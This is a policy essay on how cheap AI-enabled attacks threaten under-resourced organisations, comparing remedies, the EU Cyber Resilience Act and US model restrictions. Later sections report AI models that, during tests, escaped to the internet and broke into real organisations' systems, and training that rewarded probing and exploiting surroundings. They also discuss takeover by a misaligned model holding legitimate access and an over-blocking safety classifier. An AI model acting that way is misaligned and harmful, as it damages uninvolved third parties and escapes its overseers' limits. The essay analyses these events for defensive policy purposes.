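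Large organisations can be trailing-edge too. The US credit agency Equifax had a security chief, an IT department and regular audits. In March 2017, the US government warned it about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to keep an accurate list of its systems and automate its patching, but it had not followed the advice.

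AI tools can now build such a list by watching network traffic, and might have found the forgotten application. Murphy and Stone still expect trailing-edge organisations to benefit slowly. Every network is different, so somebody has to adapt the tool, pay to keep it running and act on what it finds. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly says that AI can easily compress an attacker's work into fewer, faster steps, but that it is harder to speed up checking alerts and coordinating repairs across several teams.

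### What changes when attacks become cheap

Many trailing-edge organisations have escaped serious attacks so far. Murphy and Stone think this is because skilled attackers were scarce and chose the targets that paid best. They expect AI to remove that protection by letting one criminal run more attacks at once, letting people with little training join in, and depriving police of some of the clues that identify attackers, such as their working hours and reused code.

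The economics are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that one attack in ten on a small clinic succeeds and brings in $50,000, so the average attempt yields $5,000. If an attempt costs $20,000, mostly in skilled labour, the attacker loses $15,000 on average and leaves clinics alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attacker gains $4,500 on average. An attack is profitable when

*p* × *V* > *C*

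where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what a success brings in and *C* is the cost of an attempt. At a cost of $20,000, the clinic was an unprofitable target as long as fewer than 40% of attempts succeeded. At $500, it has to keep that share below 1%. The clinic has become worth attacking even though its security is no worse than before.

The same fall in cost changes the picture for a whole country:

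| Invented target | Number | Average yield per attempt | Profitable at $20,000? | Profitable at $500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 200 | $1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium-sized firms | 2,000 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Clinics, schools, small utilities | 30,000 | $5,000 | No | Yes |
| Shops and clubs | 300,000 | $300 | No | No |

The number of profitable targets rises from 2,200 to 32,200. If the cost fell to $100, the shops and clubs would become profitable too.

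The number of actual attacks would probably rise less, because criminals still have to negotiate ransoms and launder the money. The formula also covers only attackers who want a profit. A state that wants to disrupt a water supply may attack at a loss.

Murphy and Stone's argument was largely a forecast when they published it in August 2025. Later events fit it, including the PaperCut campaign against hundreds of organisations and the activist who attacked 42 targets, apparently alone. These cases do not show how many more small organisations have become victims.

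Murphy and Stone argue that any restraint criminals show to avoid provoking governments is harder to maintain when there are more attackers, and that attackers misjudge the damage they will do. In 2021, the alleged attackers of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said they had not intended to cause widespread shortages.

Trailing-edge organisations usually spend more on security after an attack. That works less well if many of them need help at once, because they will compete for the same few specialists. Replacing old systems can also take years.

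### Equipment that cannot stop for an update

A water utility's pump controller is a small computer that reads sensors and switches motors on and off. It may have to run day and night, and its owner may expect it to last for decades. Restarting an office laptop interrupts someone for five minutes, but a controller that fails to restart could cut off a town's water.

The owner often has to wait for several other companies before there is an update to install. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. Operators of ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly, but owners of industrial control systems had to wait while the manufacturer added the new version of the library to its own software, tested it and released an update. Murphy and Stone report that this took weeks, and never happened where the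 manufacturer had gone out of business.

Installation can be slow as well. Suppose one engineer has to visit each of a utility's 200 pumping stations. At four stations a day, that takes ten weeks. If a working exploit appears on the first day, the average station stays exposed for about five weeks, even if the utility starts that day.

Remote updates would be faster, but the engineering blog jyn.dev advises against them for critical systems and recommends frequent updates that require physical access. An attacker who took over a remote update system could reach every pump at once. Slow updates are acceptable for equipment that is truly cut off from other networks, because few attackers can reach it. If the utility's controllers are already online, attackers could reach them easily and updates would still be slow.

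Old equipment can sometimes be repaired quickly. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that after attacks on US water systems in 2026, the company offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use and technical help. Teams developed patches and confirmed fixes while the water kept running. OpenAI does not say how many systems they repaired.

### Who bears the loss

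Suppose the clinic now faces a 4% chance of a successful attack each year. An attack would cost the clinic $200,000, and its patients and neighbouring hospitals another $300,000 through delayed treatment and stolen records. Protection costs $10,000 a year, and for simplicity we assume it stops every attack.

Protection would save the clinic an average of $8,000 a year in losses, which is less than the protection costs. It would also save patients and other hospitals $12,000 a year, so the total benefit is well above the cost. A grant of slightly more than $2,000 a year would make protection worth buying for the clinic.

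The maker of a clinic's software may be able to prevent losses from attacks much more cheaply than the clinic can. If most of the attacks use one flaw in a records program that 500 clinics run, the maker could remove it for $50,000, while the clinics would otherwise spend $5 million a year in total. But the maker loses little when a clinic closes for a week, and buyers cannot easily tell which program has fewer flaws.

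Actual attacks show similar gaps. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims sent about $250,000 to the attackers' payment address. Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation, or only about $2.57 for each person whose records it lost.

Volunteers who maintain free software have a different problem, because their users have little reason to pay individually. Suppose a $100,000 security review of Quayside would save each of 10,000 companies $100. The review would save $1 million in total, and each company's share of the cost would be $10. But no company will spend $100,000 to save $100, and each would rather let the others pay. This is partly why open-source software has a backlog of unfixed flaws.

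### Comparing the remedies

The five main remedies place the first cost on different people:

| Remedy | Who pays first | Where it works best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Software makers | New products that update themselves | Equipment already in use |
| Hosts that patch for customers | Customers, through fees | Email, websites and records | Pumps, scanners and other local machines |
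| Public funding and shared services | Taxpayers | Schools, hospitals, utilities and maintainers | Work that nobody is available to do |
| Mandatory deadlines | Organisations that must comply | Those with staff and money | Those with neither |
| Liability | Makers or owners, after a loss | Large companies | Harm that comes before the lawsuits |

Secure defaults help the school most, because nobody there has to make a decision. Cloudflare's emergency rules for PHP had the same advantage. The maker pays to design and test the default, and a mistake can affect every customer at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

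Hosting also saves work, because one team can install a patch for thousands of customers. Murphy and Stone say that cloud services get fixes in place "categorically faster" than software that customers run themselves. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy from a Washington think tank, predicts that small businesses on cloud servers will get the same protection as large corporations. It adds that the connection to those servers remains a weak point, and a thief with an employee's password may not need to attack the host.

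Large hosts can be breached too. Attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. The school should probably still move its email to a large host, since the likely alternative is a server that nobody looks after.

Public money can pay for defences that benefit people outside the organisation, such as the clinic's patients. That money buys more protection when organisations share staff. If 1,000 utilities each need a quarter of a specialist's time, they can share 250 specialists instead of each hiring one. A US body called MS-ISAC already provides threat warnings, help during incidents and other shared defences to thousands of public organisations, including schools, hospitals and utilities.

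Evidence that funding improves results is weaker. Murphy and Stone cite a 2014 healthcare study in which voluntary investment before an attack was the strongest indicator of good security. This might favour grants over compulsion, but hospitals that invest voluntarily may simply have better managers.

Deadlines for fixing security flaws force managers to act, but they can also discourage organisations from looking for flaws. A post on jyn.dev argues that organisations should have to fix each flaw within a set time of finding it, depending on the risk. A utility that never looked for flaws would then have nothing to fix, so the post also calls for frequent compulsory testing. It says the US government should pay for the repairs. A deadline doesn't help either when staff don't know that a system still needs patching. Equifax's staff believed they had finished patching within days, so a two-week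 deadline would not have led them to the application they had missed.

Liability makes a company pay for harm to others. Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue organisations that lose their data through unreasonable security, with a minimum standard set by law. They concede that this may do little to change small organisations. Liability could also take money from a public hospital when it needs that money for repairs.

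Suing software makers would put the cost on the party that can often prevent the harm most cheaply. A separate EU directive on defective products, also from October 2024, lets individuals claim compensation for some harm from faulty software, but it does not let a water utility recover its own business losses. Lawsuits are also slow, and the threat of them does not always make companies improve their security. Equifax had seen its competitor Experian suffer a breach of similar size a few years earlier and still had not fixed its own weaknesses.

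For the next year, hosting and shared services seem the best choices for trailing-edge organisations, because these options require the fewest new staff. Secure defaults and liability could achieve more over a decade, as organisations replace old products.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act combines secure defaults with legal deadlines. It became law in 2024 and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, although medical devices have their own rules. From 11 December 2027, makers of new products will have to:

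- sell them with secure settings and no known exploitable flaws;
- provide security updates, installed automatically by default where that is suitable;
- fix flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally for at least five years;
- keep a list of the product's main software components;
- report flaws in those components to their maintainers, and share any fix they have written.

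The last duty should help Quayside's volunteers. A company that repairs Quayside for use in its own product will have to give them the repair, but will not have to pay them to check it.

The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The maker must also tell affected users.

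Reports go through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and national response teams pass them on. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that the first version doesn't support automatic submission, so staff have to fill in a form for each event. The Act lets response teams delay passing on sensitive reports because a collection of reports about unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

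Products already on the market are subject to the reporting rules but mostly exempt from the others, unless the maker substantially modifies them after the 2027 date. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, makers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product, but they no longer have to handle its flaws. The owner of an old pump controller may therefore learn that attackers are exploiting it but never receive a patch. The warning is still useful because the owner can disconnect the controller.

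The Act is more lenient towards organisations with few resources. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. "Stewards", organisations that support open-source software without selling it as a product, do not have to report until December 2027 and face no fines at all.

Many companies seem unprepared. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from a year earlier. Nobody can yet say how much the Act improves security, since most of its duties have not started. The Commission has until September 2028 to report on how well the reporting website works, and until December 2030 to evaluate the whole Act.

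### Who should lead

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter calling for a "global surge" in cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the signatories and summarises the letter as a warning that only months remain to prepare.

OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* says organisations should treat defence as urgently as they would an incident and fix their most dangerous weaknesses first. Where patching would disrupt essential services, they should use other protections. It says governments should "fund cyber defense", starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies should provide model access, practical help and "significant funding". The letter gives no sums or deadlines, so it is hard to hold any signatory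 to it.

A week later, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water and power companies, local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others, and aimed for them to use it within six months. The commitment consists of cheaper access to OpenAI's own models, plus training, technical support and partnerships, rather than cash.

Even if it were cash and all of it went to the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, each would get about $20,000. That might pay for a security review, but not for replacing old control equipment.

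Free model use also helps most with scanning for flaws, the cheapest part of the job. jyn.dev argues that scanning needs little financial support, but that installing the fixes does need it. Without that support, organisations could end up with "a heap of untriaged warnings". The post credits OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes with doing a lot of good but expresses unease that both companies later sold them as products. A utility that builds its defences around a subsidised model will need other funding when the subsidy ends.

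CSIS wants the US government to coordinate the work, with technology companies supplying tools and expertise. It asks Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and to require or strongly encourage organisations to find and fix flaws. It also suggests that the government set security standards for the software it buys and apply them six months later. This would use the government's buying power without making every small business comply.

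The US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. jyn.dev considers the order inadequate because it provides no money and compels nobody. Murphy and Stone likewise argue that governments cannot leave each organisation to decide whether to invest in defence when its customers will suffer if it is attacked.

Governments are better placed than AI companies to lead, because they can require a manufacturer to support its pump controllers and raise taxes to pay for the repairs. AI companies know more about what the models can do, but they also sell the tools they recommend, so they should not decide which hospitals and utilities get help first.

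### Whether adaptation sends the bill to the wrong people

If society has to adapt to AI-enabled attacks, much of the cost falls on people who did not cause them. Crellin (2026) notes in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that the August letter followed incidents in which AI models escaped from tests and broke into several organisations. Some of the companies asking hospitals and governments to act urgently also build the models that make this necessary.

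The burden is also uneven, because small towns would pay far more per household for the same protection. If a safer control system costs $200,000, a utility with 1,000 households would have to charge each of them $200, while one with a million would have to charge each of them 20 cents.

AI companies can fairly reply that they did not create most of the flaws. Software makers sold insecure products, and owners neglected them, for years before AI could exploit the flaws. Criminals bear the main responsibility for their attacks. But it would still be unfair to charge the households in a small town, who did not write the software or choose the controller.

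The fact that some organisations cannot keep up is a strong objection to telling them to adapt without helping them pay. It is a much weaker objection to downstream defence itself, because others can fund the work. For example, only a utility can safely switch over its own pumps, but a government grant could cover the engineer's wages, and the government could raise the money from AI companies.

When a company's own model breaks into somebody's network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the company should pay for the damage. Dividing the cost of criminal attacks is harder. A tax on American AI companies would miss a Chinese company whose open-weight model the attackers had used, and investigators may never learn which model that was. Taxing AI companies according to their sales would be simpler, but it would charge careful and careless developers alike.

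General taxation is the most practical source of money at first. It spreads the cost widely, and richer taxpayers can pay more. A government could fund urgent repairs this year and recover part of the cost from AI companies and software makers later, so a small utility would not have to wait for those companies to agree on their shares of the cost.

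## Whether downstream defence should come before other responses

Besides paying for a small utility's repairs, a government could limit which models companies release, require developers to obtain a licence, try to slow AI development, or fund research on making models safe. It has to decide which of these can wait. The case for putting quick downstream measures first is strongest when the threat is people attacking computers with models that are already public. It is weaker for models that have not been released, AI systems that attack without orders, and biological weapons.

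### Five responses compared

| Response | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | Who bears the cost | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream defence | Hours for a filter, years for old equipment | Until someone finds another flaw | Software makers, owners, taxpayers | Attackers reach the organisations whose own defences failed |
| Limits on releases | Hours | Months, until another developer catches up | AI companies and their customers, including defenders | Every unprepared organisation becomes vulnerable at once |
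| Licensing | Probably a year or more, because it needs a law | As long as the law covers the models attackers use | AI companies and users of open-weight models | Attackers use unlicensed or foreign models |
| Slower development | Once the leading developers agree | As long as they all comply | Anyone who would have benefited from better models | Developers who comply fall behind those who don't |
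| Safety research | Unknown | As long as developers apply the results | AI companies and public funders | Companies release unsafe models that they believe are safe |

Limits on releases can take effect as fast as any filter. In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline within hours. But withholding a model no longer protects anyone once a rival publishes an equally capable one, whereas a repaired server still resists the same exploit when a stronger model arrives.

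In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could undo nonproliferation everywhere. Downstream defences, by contrast, usually fail one organisation at a time, though a flaw in widely used software such as PHP can expose many websites at once.

The best argument for putting downstream defence first is that the other responses mostly act on future models. Anyone can already download GLM-5.3, and a licensing law, a slowdown or a breakthrough in safety research would not change the copies that criminals hold. Protecting the targets is the only one of the five responses that can still reduce the harm those copies do, so the other four cannot make up for a month's delay in it.

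In the week before a company publishes the weights of a much stronger model, deciding to withhold them may be more urgent than any patch.

A government can usually pursue several responses at once. The responses conflict directly when a restriction takes a tool away from defenders, as the American restriction did in June.

### Thompson's case for extraordinary action

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay one of the best pieces of writing he has seen about AI. He accepts that the economic evidence so far fits the essay, but asks what happens if the essay is wrong.

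Thompson's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds a better model, which builds a better one still. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He thinks self-improving systems could develop frightening abilities faster than laws or governments can adjust. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

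Kapoor and Narayanan quote his conclusion that an abnormal technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep products that are too dangerous off the market. They complain that he doesn't say which regulations. By their own definition, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. It need not do all three, but the more of them it does, the stronger its justification has to be.

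They also expect such interventions to grow, perhaps to include controls on researchers moving between countries. A government would face the same demands again with the next powerful digital technology.

One of their precedents is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

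The comparison with restrictions on encryption has two weaknesses. First, criminals can use encryption to hide, but not to break into a hospital's computers. Restricting it took protection away from everybody, whereas withholding a model that writes exploits takes a weapon from attackers as well as a tool from defenders. Second, encryption code was so easy to copy that protesters printed it on T-shirts. A leading AI model needs expensive hardware and its developer can keep the weights private, so a restriction can hold for at least some months.

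A closer precedent dates from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between countries on export controls, added hacking tools to its list as "intrusion software". Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, recalls in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to break-ins. She was one of the American experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's practical warning, since officials meant to restrict attackers but also restricted defenders. The episode also shows that a government can eventually write a narrower rule.

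Kapoor and Narayanan's other precedent is the fuzzer, an automated bug-finding tool. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download one, but defenders used them more effectively because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if society has already absorbed "superhuman" flaw-finding, language models may not need special treatment.

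But a fuzzer typically produces only a crash, and someone then has to work out whether it can be exploited and write the exploit. Most criminals lacked the skill to do that, but models such as Mythos Preview can now do it for them. Deeper access also doesn't help the maintainers of open-source software much, because attackers can read the same code. Firefox's engineers had run fuzzers for years before Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws, so the newer tools are a large advance on fuzzers. The fuzzer precedent still holds for Mozilla, which got the tool early and had people to make the repairs, but it is a very poor guide to how a school would fare.

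The most awkward part of the reply is its explanation of why governments have neglected resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the American government's difficulty in passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies. Restricting a company is easier because the president can do it alone. If they are right, restriction may be the only one of the two responses that actually happens. They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is sensible but unlikely to produce results within a six-month buffer.

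### What the US restrictions achieved

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of Glasswing members Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

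On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic had shown Moussouris the research paper privately. She reports that the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to do a security review of the code but fixed it when asked, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could also show how to exploit it.

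Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and it chose the outside expert. But the government did not publish evidence of anything worse, and nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that they feared American companies would remove abilities that defenders already used.

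The US government allowed selected defenders to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were around 100 of them, all in the United States. Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

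So the order denied attackers something they could get elsewhere and left known defenders without Anthropic's strongest model for at least two weeks. Anthropic's older models stayed available, which limited the damage. After the model returned, Moussouris still complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hindered defenders.

The steps Anthropic agreed to afterwards may help defenders. It promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and faster warnings about serious bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it also began drafting a scale that rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's finding would probably have scored very low for what it added, which would have given officials a reason to wait.

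The government treated OpenAI's next model less strictly. At its request, the company released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. Twelve days is long enough to fix and update a browser if its maker is one of the partners, but too short for most other software.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can no longer treat the "voluntary" programme as voluntary. The administration reportedly completed its rules in August but has kept them secret, so a president could favour one company or withhold a model from political opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the programme as licensing in practice. An essay for the Harvard Law Review adds that export-control law had to be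 stretched to fit. In 2025 the same administration had rescinded the rule that was due to create a category covering model weights.

The order had all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks of an extraordinary intervention, and the results support their warning about the harms of such interventions. But the order is a poor test of restriction in general. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) likewise accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law. A review before release, with a published threshold and access for defenders from the first day, would avoid most of what went wrong in June, but its protection would last only until an open-weight model caught up.

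### When the AI system is the attacker

The arguments so far concern attackers who are people using AI. Toner says that her argument for adaptation does not cover AI takeover, in which people lose control of the systems. She writes that societies have long experience of criminals with better tools but none of machines more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are more confident, argued in 2025 that hardening infrastructure against misuse also protects it from misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

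The events of 2026 allow a limited test of whether downstream defence should come first. After OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, run by the security firm Irregular, was connected.

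ThreatCluster's *Claude Models Breach Security During Cyber Evaluations* reports that Claude got into the organisations' systems through weak passwords and services that required no login. Ordinary defences would have stopped it, just as they would have stopped a criminal. To that extent Narayanan and Kapoor are right. But the earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic notified the victims only on 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organisations had not noticed anything.

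The AI company and its testing partner could have prevented these breaches most easily. Disconnecting one test network would have protected all three victims and every other organisation that Claude might have reached. Anthropic could also do more in a day than any hospital or software maker could. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* describes how Anthropic suspended all its cyber tests on the day it noticed the possible connection.

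OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a stronger argument for work on the models themselves. OpenAI found signs that training had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Repairing Hugging Face's servers does not change what OpenAI's training rewards. Unless OpenAI changes that, its next model may behave the same way towards another organisation.

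Fines might encourage that work. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission could open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents.

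These models were trying to finish a test, not to take power, and Claude had been misinformed about where it was. A system attempting a takeover would plan for longer, hide better and perhaps not need to break in at all. Hospitals and software makers are starting to let AI models write patches and read security logs. If one of those models were misaligned, it would already be inside the defences with a legitimate password. Giving AI agents as little access as possible would limit the damage, but a firewall would not. Downstream defence therefore covers only part of the danger of takeover, and Toner was right to exclude takeover from her argument.

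### Biological attacks

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, names biology as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. A model could create this danger without being misaligned, just by making it easier for people to design and produce a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

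Patching software can be much faster than vaccinating a population. Once a browser's maker has repaired a flaw, millions of copies can download the repair overnight. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, factories have to produce every dose, and some people will refuse it. Meanwhile the disease spreads from person to person.

Biology does have good places to intervene earlier, because an attacker needs more than information. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. Toner adds disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. In her essay, she judged that models were already close to helping novices produce known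 pathogens, so the time for preparing had begun.

These physical steps could be harder to get around than anything in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs a laboratory, which can't be downloaded. But screening protects people only if nearly every supplier does it, and a failure could do far more harm than a cyberattack. If 1,000 groups attack hospitals and each has a 1% chance of success, about ten hospitals will lose their systems, and the others can learn from what happened. If three groups try to start a pandemic, also with a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3%, and there may be no smaller attack to learn from first. Stopping one of the three groups would cut that chance to about 2%, which could easily be worth more than saving all ten hospitals.

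Refusals also block fewer legitimate users in biology than in cybersecurity. Every software maintainer needs help finding flaws, but relatively few people have a legitimate need for instructions on making a dangerous pathogen. A government could therefore reasonably put downstream defence first in cybersecurity and still insist on strict model safeguards for biology. The critique of Narayanan and Kapoor rejects their view of AI but concedes that their conclusions about resilience may still hold.

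### If progress outruns repair

Toner concedes that adaptation might fail if AI improves very quickly. If several new kinds of attack arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI, she would not "particularly like our chances". This is the most serious objection to relying on downstream defence, because every repair takes time and defenders have less time when AI improves faster.

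The problem is easy to express with invented numbers. Suppose each new generation of models can find *F* serious flaws in a program that earlier models missed, a new generation arrives every *g* months, and the maintainers fix *k* flaws a month. If they cannot keep up, the number of unfixed flaws at the end of *n* generations is

*B* = *n* × (*F* − *kg*)

If a new generation of models arrives every six months and brings 60 new flaws, maintainers who repair ten a month finish just as the next generation appears. If generations arrive every three months, 30 flaws are left over each time, and the backlog reaches 120 after a year.

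The maintainers could catch up if they worked twice as fast or if the time between model generations doubled. Smaller changes to both would also be enough, for example 15 repairs a month and four months between generations. The formula multiplies the repair rate by the time between generations, so a month's delay helps more when more people use it to fix things, and doesn't help if nobody does.

Fast progress in AI could also speed up repair, since better models write and check patches faster. It would help less in a factory that has to wait for a planned shutdown to install them. Such a factory gains most from measures that do not depend on knowing the flaw, such as disconnecting a controller or keeping an offline backup. These measures become more valuable the faster AI improves, because they do not need renewing with every generation of models.

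Restrictions would also become less effective if AI systems accelerate AI research, because rivals may match a withheld model sooner. Slowing development would address the cause and help reduce the risk of takeover, but it requires competing companies and countries to agree. Thompson thinks the country that first reaches self-improving AI could gain a lasting advantage, and a government that believes this has a strong motive to refuse.

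The objection therefore supports both responses, and it makes restrictions and safety research more urgent than they would be if progress were slow. It doesn't justify postponing defence until governments have agreed on the other responses. Bengio and colleagues warn that when evidence is poor, a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. This dilemma is much less severe for a measure like hospital backups. If the forecasts of rapid progress are wrong, a slowdown will have needlessly deprived everyone of the benefits of better models, but the hospital's backups will still work against ordinary ransomware.
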